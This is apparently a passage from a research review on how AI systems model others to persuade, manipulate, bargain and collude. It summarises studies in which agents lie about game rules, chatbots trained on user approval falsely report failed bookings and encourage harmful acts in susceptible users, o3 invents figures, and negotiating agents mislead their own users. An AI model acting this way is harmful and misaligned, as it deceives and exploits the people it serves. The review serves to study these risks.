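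Piche and colleagues trained a Qwen agent to exploit a larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, using ordinary reinforcement learning without opponent shaping. GPT-OSS-120B's parameters stayed fixed. The agent learned to make false claims about the rules, such as that scissors beat rock, and then ask for more coins. GPT-OSS-120B, running with low reasoning effort, accepted. A single run against GPT-5 nano showed a similar pattern. When Piche and colleagues trained an agent the same way against a fixed Advantage Alignment agent, it learned to cooperate, because cooperation earned it the most.

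A shaper may not need an opponent that updates its parameters either. Language models also adapt to what they read during a conversation, and Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, found that another agent can exploit this kind of adaptation. They used small sequence models, which predict what comes next as language models do, in a 100-round prisoner's dilemma. The experiment had three stages:

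1. They trained an agent against many random, fixed strategies. It learned to work out which strategy it was facing and to find a good reply within a single game.
2. They froze that agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to extort it by taking advantage of the way it adapted.
3. They trained two extortionate agents against each other. Each pushed the other towards cooperation, and both became more cooperative.

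Weis and colleagues then combined these conditions by training agents half the time against each other and half the time against random strategies. These agents learned to cooperate. Agents ended up defecting if the researchers told them at the start of each game whom they were facing, or if they trained only against each other. In this setting, agents cooperated only when they had to infer what kind of opponent they had. Weis and colleagues' explanation is that learning to infer makes agents adaptable, which makes them vulnerable to extortion, and that mutual attempts at extortion lead to cooperation.

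Stages 2 and 3 of ShapeLLM used the same game and rewards, but play ended in extortion when only one player could shape the other and in cooperation when both could. LOLA and M-FOS show a similar pattern, since both took the larger share against naive learners but cooperated with copies of themselves. The payoffs therefore predict who gains when only one player can shape the other, but not when both can.

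### Misleading an observer about preferences

An agent can also manipulate another in a single encounter, by anticipating what the other will infer from its actions. *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences* (Alon, Schulz and colleagues, 2023) models this with the interactive POMDPs described earlier. In its game, a buyer enters a shop with an apple at the end of one aisle and an orange at the end of the other. The buyer walks to one fruit and eats it, and each step reduces the buyer's payoff by 1. The seller watches, infers which fruit the buyer prefers, and sets a price for each. The buyer then buys one fruit at the new prices. The buyer's values for the two fruits add up to 10, as do the two distances and the two prices.

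Suppose a buyer values the orange at 9.5 and the apple at 0.5, and the orange is nine steps away while the apple is one step away. An order-0 buyer, who ignores the seller's thinking, walks to the orange and gains 0.5. If buyers always take the better option, only someone who values the orange at more than 9 would walk that far. An order-1 seller infers this and charges about 9 for the next orange, so the buyer gains another 0.5, or 1 in total.

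An order-2 buyer foresees this and takes the nearby apple instead, at a loss of 0.5. Many buyers would take a fruit that close, so the seller learns little and prices both fruits at about 5. The buyer then buys the orange for 5 and gains 4.5, which leaves about 4 after the earlier loss. Alon and colleagues found this strategy by computing the most profitable plan for a buyer that could simulate the seller's reasoning. They did not instruct the buyer to deceive or reward it for doing so.

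An order-3 seller anticipates that the buyer may choose a fruit to mislead it. If the buyer takes a very close fruit, the seller ignores the choice and prices both fruits the same. It treats a long walk as strong evidence of a real preference, because a bluff would not be worth the walk. An order-4 buyer therefore has few chances to mislead the seller, mainly when the two fruits are about equally far away. In this game, deeper reasoning adds little after one level of deception and one of suspicion.

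Suspicion has a drawback, because a suspicious seller also ignores honest choices. *Theory-of-Mind in Partially Observed, Mixed-Motive Games* (Alon, 2026) summarises later work in which agents with a high order of theory of mind became almost paranoid. They could see through a bluff, but they also lost reward by reading hostile intent into random or harmless behaviour. Alon has since proposed a defence, the ℵ-IPOMDP, that detects when an agent's model of the other player no longer fits.

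Alon and colleagues conclude that theory of mind doesn't produce deception on its own, but does when combined with payoffs that set the two agents against each other. Their simulations don't test this directly, because every seller in them profits from charging more. But the reasoning holds in the example, since the buyer would have no reason to hide a taste for oranges if the seller used what it learned only to decide which fruit to stock.

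## Does knowing what a person thinks make an AI more persuasive?

Language models influence people mostly through conversation, and experiments show that they can change people's minds about politics and policy. It is less clear whether they do this by working out what the listener thinks, because an argument that convinces almost everyone requires no model of the listener. Testing this requires comparing the same persuader with and without information about the listener.

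### Training a persuader to anticipate objections

Han, Liu and You (2026), in *ToMAP*, made this comparison with small language models that tried to persuade other language models. Suppose the persuader has to argue that a city should ban cars from its centre. Each turn has four steps:

1. The **counterclaim predictor**, a special prompt, makes the persuader list three likely objections, such as that shops would lose customers.
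2. The **attitude predictor**, a small classifier, reads the conversation so far and estimates how strongly the target agrees with each objection.
3. The persuader sees the objections and the estimates, and writes its next argument. If the target seems sure that shops would suffer, the persuader can deal with that first.
4. The target replies and reports how far it now agrees with the ban. The persuader's reward depends on the change.

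Language models sometimes agree with both a claim and its opposite, so Han and colleagues asked the target about both, on a scale from 0 to 4, and combined the answers:

agreement = 0.5 + (score for the claim − score for its opposite) / 8

When agreement rises, the reward is the rise divided by the largest rise that was still possible. Raising a target's agreement from 0.25 to 0.5 earns 0.25/0.75, or 0.33, while raising it from 0.75 to 1 earns 1. When agreement falls, the reward is negative, and its size is the fall divided by the previous level of agreement.

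The table shows how much the target's agreement rose, in percentage points, after each side had taken three turns. The models trained by reinforcement learning (RL) alone had the same persuasion reward but neither predictor. Only Qwen2.5-7B served as a target during training.

| Persuader | Target | Untrained | RL alone | ToMAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | 8.4 | 14.7 | 19.2 |
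| | Llama 3.1-8B | 5.4 | 12.9 | 11.3 |
| | Phi-4 | 21.5 | 16.2 | 22.0 |
| | Average | 11.76 | 14.60 | 17.48 |
| Llama 3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | 10.1 | 19.0 | 23.8 |
| | Llama 3.1-8B | 7.9 | 17.7 | 18.9 |
| | Phi-4 | 19.2 | 28.6 | 30.4 |
| | Average | 12.37 | 21.76 | 24.35 |

Han and colleagues tested 18 combinations of persuader, target and topic set, using three sets of topics. ToMAP did worse than RL alone in five of them, all with targets that were not used in training. With Qwen as the persuader and Llama as the target, it did worse on every set of topics. With Qwen as the persuader and Phi-4 as the target, it did much better than RL alone, but only because RL alone had made Qwen less persuasive than it was before training. Some of what ToMAP learned therefore seems specific to the target it was trained with.

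Other tests suggest that the attitude estimates caused much of the gain. When Han and colleagues removed the predictors' output from the trained Qwen model's prompt, its average score against the Qwen target fell from 19.2 to 14.5, about the same as with RL alone. A version trained with the objections but not the attitude estimates scored only 11.9. Giving the persuader the target's actual attitudes during training raised the score only slightly, to 19.4, so the estimates were nearly as useful as the actual attitudes. However, a model may also do worse simply because its prompt lacks something it had during training. Giving the persuader attitudes from someone else's conversation would help test this.

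Untrained models gained little from the same information. GPT-4o rose from 10.2 to 11.7, and the untrained Qwen persuader fell slightly. In the car-sale negotiations described earlier, models also failed to use information they had about the other side's priorities.

These results may not carry over to people, because every target was a language model. A prompt told the targets to oppose the claim at first, and they had no experience or interests behind that view. Human readers were 78% accurate at predicting, from a conversation, what attitude the target would report. That supports Han and colleagues' measure of agreement, but doesn't show that the same arguments would persuade a person.

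### Tailoring messages to people

Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024), in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, found that tailored messages persuaded people more than generic ones, though they tested single messages, not conversations. In their most realistic study, ChatGPT wrote advertisements for each participant's most extreme trait, such as high extraversion, which the researchers already knew from a personality questionnaire. People who first saw a tailored advertisement for a weekend in Rome were willing to pay $117 more for the trip than people who first saw a generic one. For Nike sneakers, the difference was $5 and could easily be due to chance.

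Across all their studies, 20 of 33 effects were statistically significant. Most of the tests measured how persuasive people found a message or how much they said they would pay. In a stricter test, in which each person saw only one version of a message, tailoring improved the ratings but had no significant effect on willingness to pay. Many of the tests also compared matching messages with mismatched ones, so some of the difference may come from mismatched messages putting people off. Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, likewise found that people gave higher ratings to political advertisements that matched their personality, but this doesn't mean the advertisements changed their opinions.

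A dispute followed over what counts as personalisation. Hackenburg and Margetts found that political messages tailored to ten demographic attributes, such as age and party, were no more persuasive than untailored ones. Teeny and Matz objected that such attributes are a poor substitute for psychological traits. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), Hackenburg and Margetts answered that demographics strongly shape political attitudes and are the data campaigns actually have, and that their study had measured changes in attitude directly. They agreed that richer data or better models might make tailoring effective.

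Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, then tested personalisation in conversations with 76,977 people in Britain. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after talking to one of 19 models. The researchers personalised the conversations in three ways:

- They put the person's initial view, and their reasons for it, in the model's prompt.
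- They trained models on earlier conversations that included this information and nine personal details, such as age and party.
- They trained a separate model on the same data to predict which of several possible replies would be most persuasive to that person.

On average, personalisation moved people 0.43 points further, and no method added more than 1 point in any study. The average conversation moved people 9.4 points, so personalisation accounted for about a twentieth of the effect. Of the methods tested on people, the third is the closest to ToMAP, because it also trains a system to use information about the listener. But it only chose among replies that another model had written, and it did not keep an updated estimate of the person's objections.

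Instructing the model to supply facts and evidence had a larger effect, adding 2.29 points over an instruction simply to be persuasive. Conversations with more factual claims were generally more persuasive. Moral reframing, which presents an issue in terms of the listener's values, did worse than the simple instruction. So did deep canvassing, in which the persuader asks about the listener's experience. Both techniques depend more than most on the listener's point of view.

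Later studies found similar results. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), an AI instructed to supply information moved opinions 8.2 points further than randomly chosen laypeople did. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), an AI assistant argued against an expert's recommendation in a fictional scenario. People tended to side with the assistant even when it didn't tailor its arguments to them.

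Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) found a much stronger effect of personalisation in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*. They had 900 Americans debate either GPT-4 or another person for about ten minutes. Some opponents knew the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. Participants who debated GPT-4 with this information had 81% higher odds of moving towards their opponent's view than those who debated a person without it. The odds were 22% higher for GPT-4 without the information, but that difference could be due to chance. Human opponents were no more persuasive when they had the information.

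### Why the results conflict

Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) also describes the findings on personalisation as conflicting. The experiments differ in what information the AI had, how it used that information and how the researchers measured success.

| Experiment | What the AI knew | Format | Measure | Effect of tailoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matz and colleagues, trip to Rome | One personality trait | One advertisement | Stated willingness to pay | $117 more |
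| Hackenburg and Margetts | Ten demographic attributes | One political message | Change in attitude | None found |
| Salvi and colleagues | Six demographic facts | Short debate | Change in attitude | About 49% higher odds |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Initial view and reasons, sometimes with nine personal details | Conversation of up to ten turns | Change in attitude | 0.43 points out of 100 |

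The choice of measure explains part of the conflict, since people may like a message without changing their minds. It can't explain why Salvi and colleagues found an effect of demographic facts when Hackenburg and Margetts did not, because both measured attitudes. One possible reason is chance, since Salvi and colleagues held only 150 debates of each kind and the difference between informed and uninformed GPT-4 was barely significant (p = 0.04). Small experiments with barely significant results tend to overestimate effects.

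The format may matter too, because knowing which point will work is less useful when a model can make many. Salvi and colleagues told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage, so it had to be selective. They found no difference in writing style between the informed and uninformed versions, and suspect that the informed one picked better issues to raise. The models in the British study could make many points, and one version of GPT-4o made more than 25 factual claims per conversation when told to supply information.

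None of these experiments completely isolates the effect of modelling the listener. They compare AIs that received information about the listener in advance with AIs that didn't, but an AI without that information can still learn from what the person writes during a conversation. In the British study, conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model. Some of that advantage may come from responding to the listener's doubts, and some from having more space for evidence.

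### Finding out what someone wants

The game MindGames tests whether a persuader can find out what a target knows and wants, and then use that information to persuade it. In *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2025) call this ability "planning theory of mind". In one version of the game, the persuader wants the target to choose proposal A for regulating AI. The target likes fast development and strong safety controls, and at first prefers proposal C. It will switch to A if it learns that A speeds up development and that C weakens safety. But if it also learns that proposal B speeds up development and increases public trust, it will choose B.

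The persuader knows nine facts about the proposals, of which two help and two hurt. A persuader who reveals facts at random, with repeats allowed, does best with six draws. The chance of avoiding both harmful facts is then (7/9)⁶, or 0.22. If both are avoided, the chance of including both helpful facts is 0.34, so the overall success rate is 7.5%.

The target in the first experiments was a program that always chose the best option given what it knew. It answered questions truthfully but offered no other information. The persuader could see what the target knew and valued in the "revealed" condition but had to ask in the "hidden" one. People persuaded the target 22% of the time in the revealed condition and 29% in the hidden one. OpenAI's o1-preview succeeded 78% of the time in the revealed condition but was not significantly better than chance in the hidden one, largely because it rarely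 asked for this information.

Despite this failure, o1-preview may have had the ability. When Moore and colleagues showed it an example of a successful game, it won 60% of hidden games. When they made it choose on each turn between asking a question and revealing a fact, it won 80%. Each test had only 20 games, but the improvements are large. They fit the explanation that a model may be able to reason about another mind but need a cue to do so.

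In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) repeated the game with a later model, o3, and added human targets. Some human targets played a role with assigned values, and others used their own. The table shows how often the target chose the persuader's proposal.

| Target | Target's views | Human persuaders | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program | Hidden | 29% | 6% |
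| Program | Revealed | 22% | 65% |
| Person with assigned values | Hidden | 34% | 51% |
| Person with assigned values | Revealed | 35% | 66% |
| Person with their own values | Hidden | 37% | 43% |
| Person with their own values | Revealed | 54% | 94% |

With the views hidden, o3 was at least as good as human persuaders at convincing people, although it asked them less than one question per game on average. Instead, it revealed a lot of information. To see whether the information alone was convincing, Moore and colleagues worked out what the program would have chosen after each conversation. In the hidden games with assigned values, o3's facts would have convinced the program only 2% of the time.

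The people weren't necessarily gullible. Those with assigned values almost never chose worse for themselves than the program did, and in 19% of games they chose better. When two proposals were equally good, the program kept its first choice, whereas a person could agree to the persuader's. People also volunteered what they wanted, so o3 had less need to ask.

In the results for people with their own values, o3's success rate rose from 43% to 94%, which suggests that information about the listener can help a great deal. But the 94% comes from just 18 games. Moore and colleagues excluded 65 others because the target's first choice didn't match the values the target had given in a survey. When they relaxed this rule, the improvement was no longer significant. o3 also dates from April 2025, and the strongest models of late 2026 may be much better at asking questions.

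Current models can therefore persuade people without inferring much about them, and having information about the listener in advance has usually made them only slightly more persuasive, if at all. ToMAP and the revealed games show that this could change, because some models can use knowledge of a target's views once they have it. A persuader probably benefits most from this knowledge when it can make only a few points or when some of the facts would hurt its case.

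### Where tailoring becomes manipulation

Rational persuasion gives listeners relevant facts and sound reasons to examine, while manipulation bypasses or degrades their reasoning. Tailoring a message to a person can do either. One of Matz and colleagues' advertisements for extraverts described Rome's nightlife and the chance to make friends, a relevant reason for someone who enjoys company. If a phone advertisement merely adopts a tone that extraverts like, it gives them no reason to pay more for the phone.

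Moore and colleagues connect their results to a psychological theory that distinguishes two routes to persuasion. On the central route, people weigh the content of an argument. On the peripheral route, they respond to cues such as confidence, friendliness or the number of points. A persuader who understands the listener's concerns can use the central route by answering them, but a persuader can also pretend to understand. In *I understand your perspective*, Dönmez and Falenska (2025) had three older models reply to posts from an online forum where people invite others to change their minds. Nearly every reply expressed trust in the writer, often with the phrase in the paper's title. Because the models used such language with almost everyone, it is no evidence that they understood any particular writer. In 83% of comparisons, crowdworkers still thought the AI's reply more likely to change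 the writer's mind than a human reply that had actually done so.

A persuader can also mislead with true statements. To win MindGames, it has to hide the facts that would lead the target to choose proposal B, the target's best option. It reveals only accurate facts, but selects them to produce a choice the target would reject if fully informed. Knowing the target's values makes this selection more effective.

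Every advocate leaves things out, and doing so is not always manipulation. In court, the other side can supply what a lawyer omits, and the jury knows the lawyer is partisan. Someone who asks an AI assistant for advice may hear only one side and assume the assistant has no stake in the answer. A useful test is whether the person would still be convinced after learning what the persuader left out and why it chose its arguments. The advertisement for Rome would probably pass this test, but a winning argument in MindGames would not.

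In one game, o3 invented numbers as well as choosing which true facts to share. The rules specified only whether each proposal would raise, lower or not affect safety, development speed and public trust, not by how much. After learning that the target disliked all three, o3 claimed that its own proposal would reduce safety by about ten points and raise the other two by only about three each. These numbers made its proposal look best for that target. The target was a program that ignored them, but a person might have taken them into account.

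An AI can manipulate people without modeling what they think. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a version of GPT-4o to supply information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Few people can check dozens of claims during a nine-minute chat. But the false claims may not be why people were persuaded, because when the researchers told a Llama model to make up information, it made more false claims and was no more persuasive.

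## Can AI systems use models of people to take advantage of their choices?

An AI system can gain from people's choices without changing their opinions. It might time rewards so that someone keeps choosing the same option, or work out the most a buyer will pay and hold out for that price. Researchers can measure these gains by recording how often people choose the option and how much buyers pay.

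### Learning to steer people

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, built a system that steers people's choices in three steps:

1. They recorded people playing a simple game and trained a small neural network to predict each player's next choice.
2. They used this network as a stand-in for people while they trained a second system, the adversary, by reinforcement learning. The adversary earned a reward when the stand-in behaved as the researchers wanted.
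3. They tested the adversary on new people recruited online. In two of the three games, the first network followed each person's play and gave the adversary an updated summary.

The adversary therefore planned around how people learn, much as opponent shaping does with learning agents.

| Game | What the adversary controlled | People tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing between two squares | Which square would pay on each trial | 157 | People chose the target square 70% of the time |
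| Pressing a key at common signals but not rare ones | When the rare signals appeared | 139 | 11.7 errors on average, against 9.5 with random timing |
| Ten-round trust game | How much of each investment to repay | 209 | The adversary earned significantly more than a trustee that repaid at random |

In the first game, the adversary had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square, so neither was better overall. It placed the non-target square's rewards mostly on trials when the person was unlikely to choose that square. Suppose all 50 rewards fall on trials when the person has an 80% chance of choosing the target. The person then receives about 20 of the target's rewards and only 5 of the other square's, so the target looks much better.

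A person in this example still collects 25 rewards, as many as someone who chooses at random, so steering people doesn't necessarily leave them worse off. In the trust game, the adversary did profit at people's expense. It repaid generously in the early rounds to encourage investment, then cut its repayments sharply and kept everything in the last round.

The adversary needed a model of people in particular. Dezfouli and colleagues trained another adversary against Q-learning, a standard learning algorithm. It got the Q-learning program to choose the target 73% of the time, but got the network that imitated people to do so only 58% of the time. The adversary trained on human data achieved 76% against that network and 55% against Q-learning.

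The network predicted choices without explicitly representing goals or beliefs, so this is opponent modelling without theory of mind. In the key-pressing game, the adversary had no access to each person's responses. It placed more of the rare signals late in the task, when people in general made more mistakes.

In *Attractor Inversion*, George, Iyer and colleagues have since used a much smaller network of four units to explain how such adversaries work and to detect reward schedules that covertly steer people. *Adversarial Testing in LLMs* (2025) uses similar choice and trust games to look for weaknesses in language models.

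### Training on approval

A chatbot can learn to take advantage of people even when nobody intends it to. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by language models. Each round of training made well-rated replies more likely and badly rated ones less likely.

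The chatbot quickly learned harmful behaviour that earned good ratings. For example, it learned to tell users that a booking had succeeded when the booking tool had failed, an error they couldn't see. In therapy-style conversations, it learned to encourage drug use, violence or theft when users wanted encouragement. Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters also became more harmful.

In a further experiment, only some of the therapy users rewarded the chatbot for encouraging their harmful behaviour, while the rest preferred sound advice. Even when just 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to encourage them and treat everyone else appropriately. It identified the susceptible users from background information in its prompt, which might suggest that a user was gullible or depended heavily on the chatbot. The result held even when the prompt didn't describe these users as gullible.

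The ratings explain why so few users were enough. Among 100 users, a chatbot that encourages everyone pleases 2 and displeases 98. A chatbot that encourages only those 2 gains their approval without losing anyone else's, so training favours a model that can tell users apart. The risk is lower with paid raters, because the model usually knows nothing about the person who will rate its reply.

Williams and colleagues tried two fixes. They first mixed data from standard safety datasets into the training. Even when the safety data made up 75% of the total, it did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, although the models scored better on tests for toxicity and sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user). These tests were also poor at detecting the problem. When 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model scored no worse than the original.

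The second fix used GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations before each round of training. This often reduced the harm, but it also led the chatbot to replace lying about failed bookings with talking users out of booking, for instance by raising doubts about the weather at their destination. The filter was worse at recognising this subtler behaviour.

The experiment involved no real users, so it doesn't show how many people would reward bad advice. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence that a minority might. In that study, 34 people saw manipulative and neutral replies in 11 scenarios. They readily noticed false authority and invasions of privacy, but often took flattery and politeness for normal chatbot behaviour. A few preferred manipulative replies even after recognising the manipulation, because they found the replies comforting, convenient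 or entertaining. Training a model on those people's ratings would reward it for manipulating users.

Shi and colleagues also cite Ibrahim and colleagues, who found that training language models to be warmer made them more sycophantic and less reliable, especially when users expressed vulnerability. Chatbots may therefore give vulnerable people worse answers even if developers train them only to be friendly.

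### Agents of unequal strength

People may also lose out in a market because someone else has a better AI agent. Anthropic tested this with 69 of its employees in Project Deal, the office marketplace described earlier. It ran the experiment in December 2025 and published the results in April 2026. Claude interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell. The agents then negotiated without human involvement.

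Anthropic ran four versions of the market. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. The table lists the price differences mentioned earlier and other measures of Opus's advantage. The smaller the p-value, the harder it is to attribute the difference to chance.

| Measure | Advantage of Opus | p-value |
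|---|---|---|
| Price received for the same item | $2.68 more | 0.030 |
| Price paid for the same item | $2.45 less | 0.015 |
| Deals per person | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Chance of selling an item | 6.6 percentage points higher | 0.057 |
| Satisfaction with a deal, from 1 to 7 | 0.22 points higher | 0.378 |

The people with weaker agents mostly didn't notice. Of the 28 participants who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 17 preferred the Opus results and 11 preferred the Haiku results, a difference that could easily be chance. They compared the results side by side, without knowing which model had produced them. In a real market, people would see only one result and be even less likely to notice. But their preferences also depended on which goods the agent bought and sold, so preferring the Haiku results wasn't necessarily a mistake.

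No employees lost money by being represented by Haiku, because they exchanged only the goods traded in one of the all-Opus markets. That market produced 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

Opus's advantage reflects its overall ability, not just how well it inferred intentions. For example, Opus asked $60 for a lab-grown ruby, and competing buyers pushed the price up to $65. Haiku asked $40 for the same ruby and accepted $35. The asking prices were set before the bargaining began, so the $20 difference between them didn't come from reading a buyer's replies.

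### Bargaining directly with people

AI agents can already outbargain trained people in some settings. In *PieArena*, Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026) had business students negotiate with GPT-5 at the end of a negotiation course. When students were selling a property and only the price was negotiable, GPT-5 took 60.3% of the surplus on average. In a job negotiation with several terms, the students had extra coaching and took 53.8%, but their lead over GPT-5 was not statistically significant.

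The property negotiations also tested whether GPT-5 did better with help understanding the other side. In half of them, a program prompted it to keep track of what the student seemed to want and then plan its strategy. GPT-5 took a larger share with this help, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.21). It also beat the students when it didn't have this help. With only 34 negotiations of each kind in the main analysis, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. GPT-5 may also have been making similar inferences without the prompts.

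The same program had a clearer effect on cooperation between some weaker models. When two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 negotiated a job offer, they achieved 80% of the greatest possible joint surplus without the program and 90% with it. Pairs of students averaged 87%. The program prompted the models to plan as well as to consider the other side's perspective, so the improvement may not come from better inference alone.

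Bargaining over price alone also seems to encourage deception. In negotiations between models, a language-model judge found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 lied in about 23% of multi-issue negotiations and 50% of price-only ones. Zhu, Cui and colleagues suggest this is because claims about costs or rival offers are hard to check. Models that lied more than their opponents tended to take a slightly larger share.

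Some models bargain worse than GPT-5. In *PrefBench* (2026), language models sold goods to simulated buyers with hidden preferences. The models tended to settle immediately and earned much less than a simple program that made gradual concessions.

People's attitudes to AI can also put the AI's side at a disadvantage. Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026), in *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, had 2,234 people bargain in groups of three over how to split 12 points. Any two players could make a deal and leave out the third. The screen labelled some players as AI and others as human, although all were human. In groups with both labels, the players labelled AI earned about 18% less than those labelled human.

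Most of this gap came from worse terms, and the rest from being left out of deals. When players labelled as human faced one opponent labelled "human" and one labelled "AI", they first offered the "human" 3.3 points and the "AI" 2.4. The disadvantage was about the same when the instructions described the AI as acting for a person. Someone who sends a skilled AI agent to bargain may lose some of the benefit because others offer it less. The experiment lasted only ten rounds, and *Personality engineering with AI agents* (2026) describes mixed results in the wider evidence on whether people treat AI negotiators like human ones.

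### Can the same model serve the person?

An assistant also needs a good model of the person it serves. To shop well for someone, it has to know their tastes and budget. A chatbot that recognises a gullible user could be especially careful with them, though in the experiment by Williams and colleagues, approval ratings rewarded chatbots for taking advantage of such users.

Dezfouli and colleagues provide the best evidence for this objection. They trained a second trustee with the same model of human investors but rewarded it for making both players' total earnings as equal as possible. For example, if an investor sends 10 of their 20 units, the trustee receives 30. If it returns a third of that, both players end up with 20. In a test with 155 new people, this trustee produced a smaller gap in earnings than either the selfish trustee or one that repaid at random. The same model of people could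 therefore be used to exploit them or treat them fairly, depending on what the trustee was rewarded for.

An agent that infers other people's preferences for its own gain can also help them when every trade needs their consent. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) studied a game in which three players trade coloured chips that are worth different amounts to each of them. If a player who values a blue chip at $0.20 trades it to one who values it at $0.90, they share a gain of $0.70. A Bayesian agent kept probabilities for the other players' values and ruled out any values that didn't fit the trades they accepted or refused. It then proposed the trade with the highest expected profit for itself.

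In the version with three kinds of chip, groups of Bayesian agents reached up to 80% of the maximum total gain, compared with 59% for groups of people and 62% for groups of language models. But people never played against these agents, so the results don't show who would have gained in a mixed group.

In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing this by giving 243 people access to AI help in a similar game. When people could let an AI trade for them, the players who traded without its help gained 21.6% more. The AI's proposals created more value than people's own, and the other players shared in that value. Even so, only 19% of participants preferred to have an AI trade for them, while 44% preferred one that suggested trades and left the decision to them. The experiment didn't isolate the effect of the AI's inferences about other players.

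An agent that works for someone may still treat them badly. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (Pan, Lyu et al., 2026) compared negotiating agents that could consult a simulated user with agents that had only written instructions. Consultation raised the user's payout by 13.7% on average, but in 14.3% of games the agent misled or pressured its user, for example by misreporting an offer or inventing a deadline. This behaviour did not correlate with the payout and continued when the user sent only neutral stock replies, so it looks more like unreliability than a strategy based on knowledge of the user.

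A faithful agent can also reveal its user's limits to the other side. In *When Agents Shop for You*, Alavi and Nozari (2026) had a language model shop for headphones on behalf of fictional consumers, such as a consultant who often takes long flights. Each consumer's description was meant to suggest a maximum price, from $50 to $500, without stating it. A second language model estimated that price from the conversation with the seller.

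The estimates rose by about $1 for every $1 increase in the intended maximum, with an average error of $48. When the shopping agent had an exact budget and instructions to keep it secret, the estimates rose by only $0.21 per dollar, and the average error was $92. Removing personal details from the conversations made little difference, because the agent's questions and reactions to prices still suggested what the consumer could afford.

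The consumers were invented, so the result may partly show that two language models associate the same kinds of people with the same budgets. Real people with similar jobs and tastes can have very different limits. The second model estimated the maximum price but didn't try to charge it. In the rice negotiations described earlier, sellers that knew the buyer's limit captured less than half of the surplus before further training.

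Still, the experiment shows that giving the assistant good intentions isn't enough to protect the user. The buyer's agent needs to know roughly what the buyer can spend, but the seller doesn't need to know. Alavi and Nozari argue that telling the agent to keep quiet can't solve this problem, because how the agent shops reveals the budget. They suggest sending requests through an anonymous intermediary, rotating consumer profiles or aggregating information across consumers. Each would make it harder to work out an individual's budget, but would also make the agent's choices less personal.

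## Does predicting rivals lead pricing agents to collude?

Sellers can also gain at buyers' expense by predicting each other. If every seller expects rivals to retaliate against a price cut, none may cut, and prices can stay above the competitive level without any agreement or communication. Economists call this tacit collusion. Here, using a model of others to cooperate is itself harmful, because customers pay the higher prices. Pricing agents may not need such a model, though, because much simpler programs also arrive at high prices.

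### The pricing game

Most experiments use repeated Bertrand competition, in which all the firms set their prices at the same time in each period. Customers then decide what to buy, and each firm sees every price and its own sales and profit.

Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, used a market of four firms with similar but not identical products, each of which costs 1.00 to make. If firm i charges pᵢ, its sales are

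qᵢ = exp((2 − pᵢ)/0.25) / (1 + Σ exp((2 − pⱼ)/0.25))

The sum is over all four firms, and the 1 represents customers who buy nothing. A firm that cuts its price takes customers from its rivals and attracts some who would otherwise have bought nothing. Firm i's profit is (pᵢ − 1) × qᵢ.

Two prices serve as benchmarks. At 1.33, no firm can raise its profit for that period by changing only its own price, so this is the competitive price. At 2.05, the four firms earn as much in total as a single monopolist that owned them all. Each firm earns about 0.08 per period at the competitive price and 0.20 at the monopoly price. The collusion index shows where the actual profit lies between these two levels:

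Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

An average profit of 0.14, for example, gives an index of 0.5. The index also falls when prices rise so far that customers leave, so a low or negative value doesn't always mean low prices.

Suppose all four firms charge 2.05 and one cuts its price to 1.50. In that period it earns 0.34, and each rival's profit drops to 0.08. If the rivals then charge the competitive price forever, the firm that cut its price also earns 0.08 in every later period. Whether the cut pays depends on the discount factor δ, which is how much the firm values 1 unit of profit in the next period compared with 1 unit now. Keeping the price at 2.05 is at least as good as cutting it when

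0.20/(1 − δ) ≥ 0.34 + 0.08δ/(1 − δ)

This simplifies to δ ≥ 0.14/0.26, or about 0.54. A slightly smaller cut, to a price of about 1.60, would earn the firm more (0.355), which raises the threshold to about 0.56.

A temporary punishment can also deter the price cut. One period of competitive prices costs the firm 0.12δ, which is always less than the 0.14 it gained from cutting to 1.50. Two periods cost it 0.12(δ + δ²), which is enough if δ is at least 0.69.

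This assumes the firm expects its rivals to retaliate. It could form that expectation by reasoning about what they want, or learn by trial and error that price cuts end up reducing its profits.

### Collusion by trial and error

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, showed that trial and error can be enough. Their agents used Q-learning, which keeps a table with a score for each possible price in each situation. After charging price a in situation s, earning profit π and arriving in situation s′, the agent updates one score:

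new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × (π + δ × best score in s′)

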